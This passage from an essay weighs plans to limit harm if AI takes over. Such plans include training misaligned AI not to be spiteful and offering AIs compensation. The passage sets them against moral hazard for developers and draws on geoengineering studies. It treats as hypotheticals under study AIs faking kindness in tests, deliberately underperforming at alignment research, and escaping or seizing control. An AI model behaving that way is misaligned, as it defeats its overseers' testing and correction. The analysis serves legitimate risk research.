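The author thinks developers might manage some of this even if they can't align AI. It may be very hard to make an AI that lets people correct it, but fairly easy to make one that isn't spiteful. Research on how training shapes an AI's personality could also help with both, so the work needn't compete with alignment research. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends working on AI's values as well as on keeping it under control.

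Developers would find it hard to know whether any of these traits would last, because the traits would matter most once humans had lost control, and developers can't stage that situation in advance. An AI trained to be kind in tests might be kind only in situations that resemble the tests. As a last resort, Forethought suggests training several AIs in different ways and releasing the one that does best, but warns that the AIs might work out what the testers wanted and fake it.

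A botched attempt could even make a takeover worse. An AI that understood human values very well but had one instruction reversed might do more harm than an AI that didn't care about humans at all. *Project Ideas* says all of these plans would be "significantly worse" than successful alignment, and doesn't present any of them as a substitute for it.

### How the planning could hurt or help

Such proposals are easy to quote out of context. *Project Ideas* says it is "reasonably likely" that a misaligned AI would spare humans because of trade with distant civilizations, and discusses how to make this more likely. An accelerationist could quote that phrase as an expert's admission that a takeover would turn out fine. People have similarly repeated the remark attributed to Minsky without its "if" and "might".

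Planning for a takeover can also suggest that experts have given up. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post urged people to keep trying, but many readers remembered mainly the title. Few people have the skills to study how training shapes an AI's character, and if they spend a year studying spite in AIs, they can't spend it on alignment unless the same experiments serve both purposes.

The most serious worry is about developers. Economists use the term moral hazard for insured people's tendency to take less care. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, give the example of property owners who do less to prevent fires because the insurer would pay for most of the damage. An AI company is already in a similar position, since it would keep the profits it made by moving fast, while everyone would share the harm from a takeover. Damage limitation could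 also give the company an excuse, since it might tell regulators that its AI had passed every test for spite and would treat people decently even if it escaped.

Planning for life after a takeover may also persuade some people to take prevention more seriously. People don't usually make detailed plans for a disaster they think is imaginary, so a researcher who spends years trying to make a takeover survivable evidently believes one could happen.

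Admitting that humans might survive can also make a warning more believable. Someone who insists that everyone will die has to rule out every way some people might live. A listener who thinks of one may dismiss the rest of the warning, including the part about losing control. Adding later that losing control would be terrible too can look like a retreat. Johanna's finding that readers thought her fear article less credible than the others fits this argument, although she didn't test whether admitting that humans might survive would have helped.

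Some damage limitation might directly lower the probability of takeover. *notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* proposes that developers honestly offer AIs some compensation for their work. A misaligned AI might then reveal that it was misaligned, which would show developers that their methods weren't working. It might also stop deliberately doing badly at alignment research. These benefits depend on the AI believing the offer, and a company would lose some of the added safety if it cited its own generosity as a reason to move faster.

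### When damage limitation is worth it

Suppose that a takeover has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Damage limitation would cut that loss by a fraction *f*, but would also cost prevention some support, people or money, which would raise the probability of takeover by *d*. The expected loss is *p* × *L* without the work and (*p* + *d*) × (1 − *f*) × *L* with it. Leaving aside what the work itself costs, it pays only if

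*d* < *p* × *f* / (1 − *f*)

If *p* is 20 percent and *f* is 5 percent, the limit is about one percentage point. If a takeover causes a loss of 100 units, the expected loss starts at 20. Damage limitation would reduce that to 19 if it had no effect on prevention. If it also raised the probability of takeover to 21 percent, the expected loss would be 19.95, and almost all the benefit would be gone. At 22 percent, the expected loss would be 20.9, which is higher than it would be without the work.

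A few essays may be unable to raise the probability of takeover by one percentage point, but they also wouldn't cut the loss by 5 percent. For small projects, the limit on the rise is roughly *p* × *f*. A project that cut the loss by a tenth of a percent would do net harm if it raised the probability of takeover by more than about a fiftieth of a percentage point. That rise has to include any reduction in the probability that the same people would have achieved by working on prevention instead.

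Pessimists can accept a larger increase in the probability of takeover. Someone who puts that probability at 95 percent and thinks damage limitation would cut the loss from a takeover by 10 percent should support the work even if it made takeover certain. If the work instead lowered the probability of takeover, as offering compensation might, it would be worthwhile even if it did nothing to reduce the loss.

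The value of *f* depends heavily on what people think is bad about a takeover. Consider again the person who counts control of the future as 9 units and everyone's lives as 1, and the person with the opposite priorities. Suppose a takeover has a 20 percent chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, and damage limitation could save some or all of those people but give them no more control.

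| What counts most | Effect on deaths | Loss before and after | Cut in the loss (*f*) | Largest acceptable rise in the probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (9 to 1) | From 50% to 25% | 9.5 to 9.25 | 2.6% | 0.5 points |
| Control (9 to 1) | From 50% to none | 9.5 to 9 | 5.3% | 1.1 points |
| Lives (9 to 1) | From 50% to 25% | 5.5 to 3.25 | 41% | 14 points |
| Lives (9 to 1) | From 50% to none | 5.5 to 1 | 82% | Any rise |

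The person who cares mostly about control would accept a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a takeover, even to save every life. The person who cares mostly about lives could accept a rise of 14 points to halve the deaths. They could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to fund the work.

A small utopia might be better than the table suggests if its people could govern themselves. Someone who wants humans to run their own lives might feel that this restored most of what a takeover would destroy, but someone who wants humanity to shape the wider universe would get almost nothing from it, because the solar system is a negligible part of what an AI could reach.

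### Experiments on a backup plan for the climate

The condition is useful only if people have some idea of *d*, which no experiment on AI seems to have measured. The closest evidence is about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Critics have long feared that even talking about it would weaken support for cutting emissions.

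In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk and her co-authors tested this fear by giving Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about the risks and benefits of spraying particles, while another read more about future climate change, to control for the length of the text.

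People who read about geoengineering bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.22 for those who read the longer climate text and 4.0 for those who read only the basic text. These differences could be due to chance. After adjusting for characteristics such as education and a sense of moral obligation, the researchers estimated that reading about geoengineering led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets than the basic text did, a statistically significant difference.

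That adjustment is a weakness because people answered the attitude questions after reading the texts, which could have changed their answers. The researchers also analyzed responses from only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly because the others had rushed or answered "don't know" to important questions. It is safer to conclude that the study found no sign of a fall in effort than that it found a rise.

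Of those who read about geoengineering, 42 percent said it made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3 percent said it made them less alarmed. Even people who thought it would work didn't buy fewer carbon offsets. The researchers suggest that some people wanted to cut emissions so that nobody would have to resort to spraying particles into the atmosphere.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo took more care to hide what they were studying. They had 2,284 Americans read about abortion, gene editing and a third topic, which was either geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts. They could give money to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions, and they said whether they supported a carbon tax and planned to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant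 effect, and further tests gave evidence against an effect large enough to matter.

For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for an American environmental group. They counted how many people liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Mentioning geoengineering rather than only ordinary climate policy made little difference, except with extreme messengers and wording. The sample was very large, but liking a page takes a second and shows very little about whether someone would support an expensive policy.

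*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people had to consider what others would do with a backup plan, which someone reading an article alone doesn't have to do. In the experiment, 120 students played a game in groups of three. In each round, players had 100 units of money and could invest some of it in protecting their group from a disaster. After five rounds, some groups could also use geoengineering, which was free but could reduce only part of the damage.

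Investment fell over time, as it usually does in such games, but it fell less when geoengineering was available. Players with that option invested an average of 41 units, compared with 32.6 for players without it. This is probably because the highest level of geoengineering any player chose applied to the whole group, and too much was harmful. By investing more at the start, players could reduce the need for geoengineering and so the harm from someone overdoing it.

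*The results are in* counts 13 studies of whether hearing about geoengineering reduces support for cutting emissions, and only one found that it did. That exception matters a lot for claims that superintelligent AI would keep humans around. According to SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, support fell only when people read that geoengineering was a "great solution" and that little more was needed to avoid the worst of climate change.

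A promise that AI will look after humans is much closer to that text than to a balanced account of a risky technology. "Researchers are trying to make sure that an AI that seizes power would let some of us live" might alarm people as the idea of spraying particles did, but "AI will give us a small utopia" might not. If the comparison holds, cheerful quotations from work on damage limitation would do more harm than the work itself.

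### How far the comparison goes

These experiments measured what members of the public did after reading or playing a game. Far fewer people decide how fast AI develops, and they have much more to gain from an excuse. SRM360 says studies of individuals "tell us nothing" about how companies, interest groups or governments might react, and thinks some interest groups will probably promote geoengineering as an alternative to rapid emissions cuts. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a policy brief based largely on an article by Wagner and Merk, calls the danger "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it, but argues that this doesn't justify refusing to research geoengineering.

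*The results are in* also distinguishes discussing geoengineering from using it. The experiments are about discussion, so they can't show whether governments would cut emissions more slowly once they had a working way to cool the planet, or whether AI companies would become more careless once they thought their AIs were kind. The 29 specialists that SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* asked in November 2025 disagreed about whether geoengineering would speed up or slow down progress on emissions.

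In *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, Peeters (2025) argues that relying on backup plans reduces effort and that people should concentrate on urgent emissions cuts. He counts adaptation, such as building flood barriers, as a backup plan. In the 1990s, people worried that talking about adaptation would undermine emissions cuts, but it became an accepted part of climate policy as the damage grew and cuts came slowly. SRM360 says it is hard to tell whether the world would have cut emissions faster without adaptation. Opponents of strict cuts have promoted adaptation as an alternative.

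Humans couldn't start training an AI to be less spiteful after it had taken over, which is a strong reason to do some of the work early. Planners for climate change did wait, but a city can still build a flood barrier after its first bad flood. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* similarly argues that opposing geoengineering research adds to the risks of both climate change and geoengineering. But research can't easily show that a backup plan for an AI takeover would fail, because nobody can test the plan under a real takeover.

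Opinion about AI might also be easier to change than opinion about the climate. Most people in these experiments had heard about climate change for years and may already have made up their minds. Few people have thought much about what a superintelligence would do with them, so a single reassuring idea could have a larger effect, and so could an alarming one.

In a climate game described by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, players acting as policymakers somewhat expected geoengineering to make the players acting as citizens reduce their efforts, but the citizens didn't reduce them. People who work on AI risk could misjudge the public in the same way and needlessly avoid discussing whether humans might survive a takeover.

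### How to talk about survival

People can be open about the chance that humans survive by warning of takeover rather than extinction. An estimate that humans would survive doesn't refute that warning. The objection is that "takeover" is less vivid and easier to misunderstand, since people may picture a change of government or robots in a film. "Violent takeover" is clearer about the danger but leaves out an AI that gains power peacefully and then never gives it up. Extinction is also a real possibility, and someone who thinks it likely would mislead people by never mentioning it.

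Speakers can also mention the loss of control whenever they give a survival estimate, as Greenblatt does in his notes for Redwood Research. But a journalist can quote the number and leave out the rest. Putting both in one sentence would make that harder, as in "about half of us might live, with no say in what happened to us." Even then, the loss of control won't trouble listeners who feel they have no say now.

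The same estimate can also sound very different depending on its wording. "Half of humanity would survive" and "four billion people would die" describe the same outcome. Giving both numbers is fairer than choosing the one that better suits the speaker's argument, though the resulting sentence is clumsy and few people will repeat it. Speakers should also say that the estimate applies only if AI takes over. Otherwise, listeners may think that half of humanity is already doomed or that a takeover is inevitable.

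People who propose damage limitation can say that it is a poor second best and name something that would make it less necessary, such as a law or a particular line of alignment research. This should help keep listeners from assuming that the experts have given up. But it could sound like a ritual disclaimer, especially from a company that is cutting its spending on prevention. Such a company would be more convincing if it published how much it spends on prevention and on damage limitation.

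Some advocates may prefer to discuss survival only among specialists. That would keep optimistic quotations out of the news for a while. But the discussions are already on public websites, and anyone who learned that campaigners had hidden their real estimates would have good reason to distrust them.

Wording may matter less than who is speaking. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American voters saw messages that presented geoengineering as an addition to emissions cuts, a replacement for them, or a moral hazard. Whether the message came from the voter's own party strongly affected trust and support, and overshadowed any effect of the wording. If people react to messages about AI in the same way, a carefully balanced statement about survival will do little good when the audience already distrusts the speaker.
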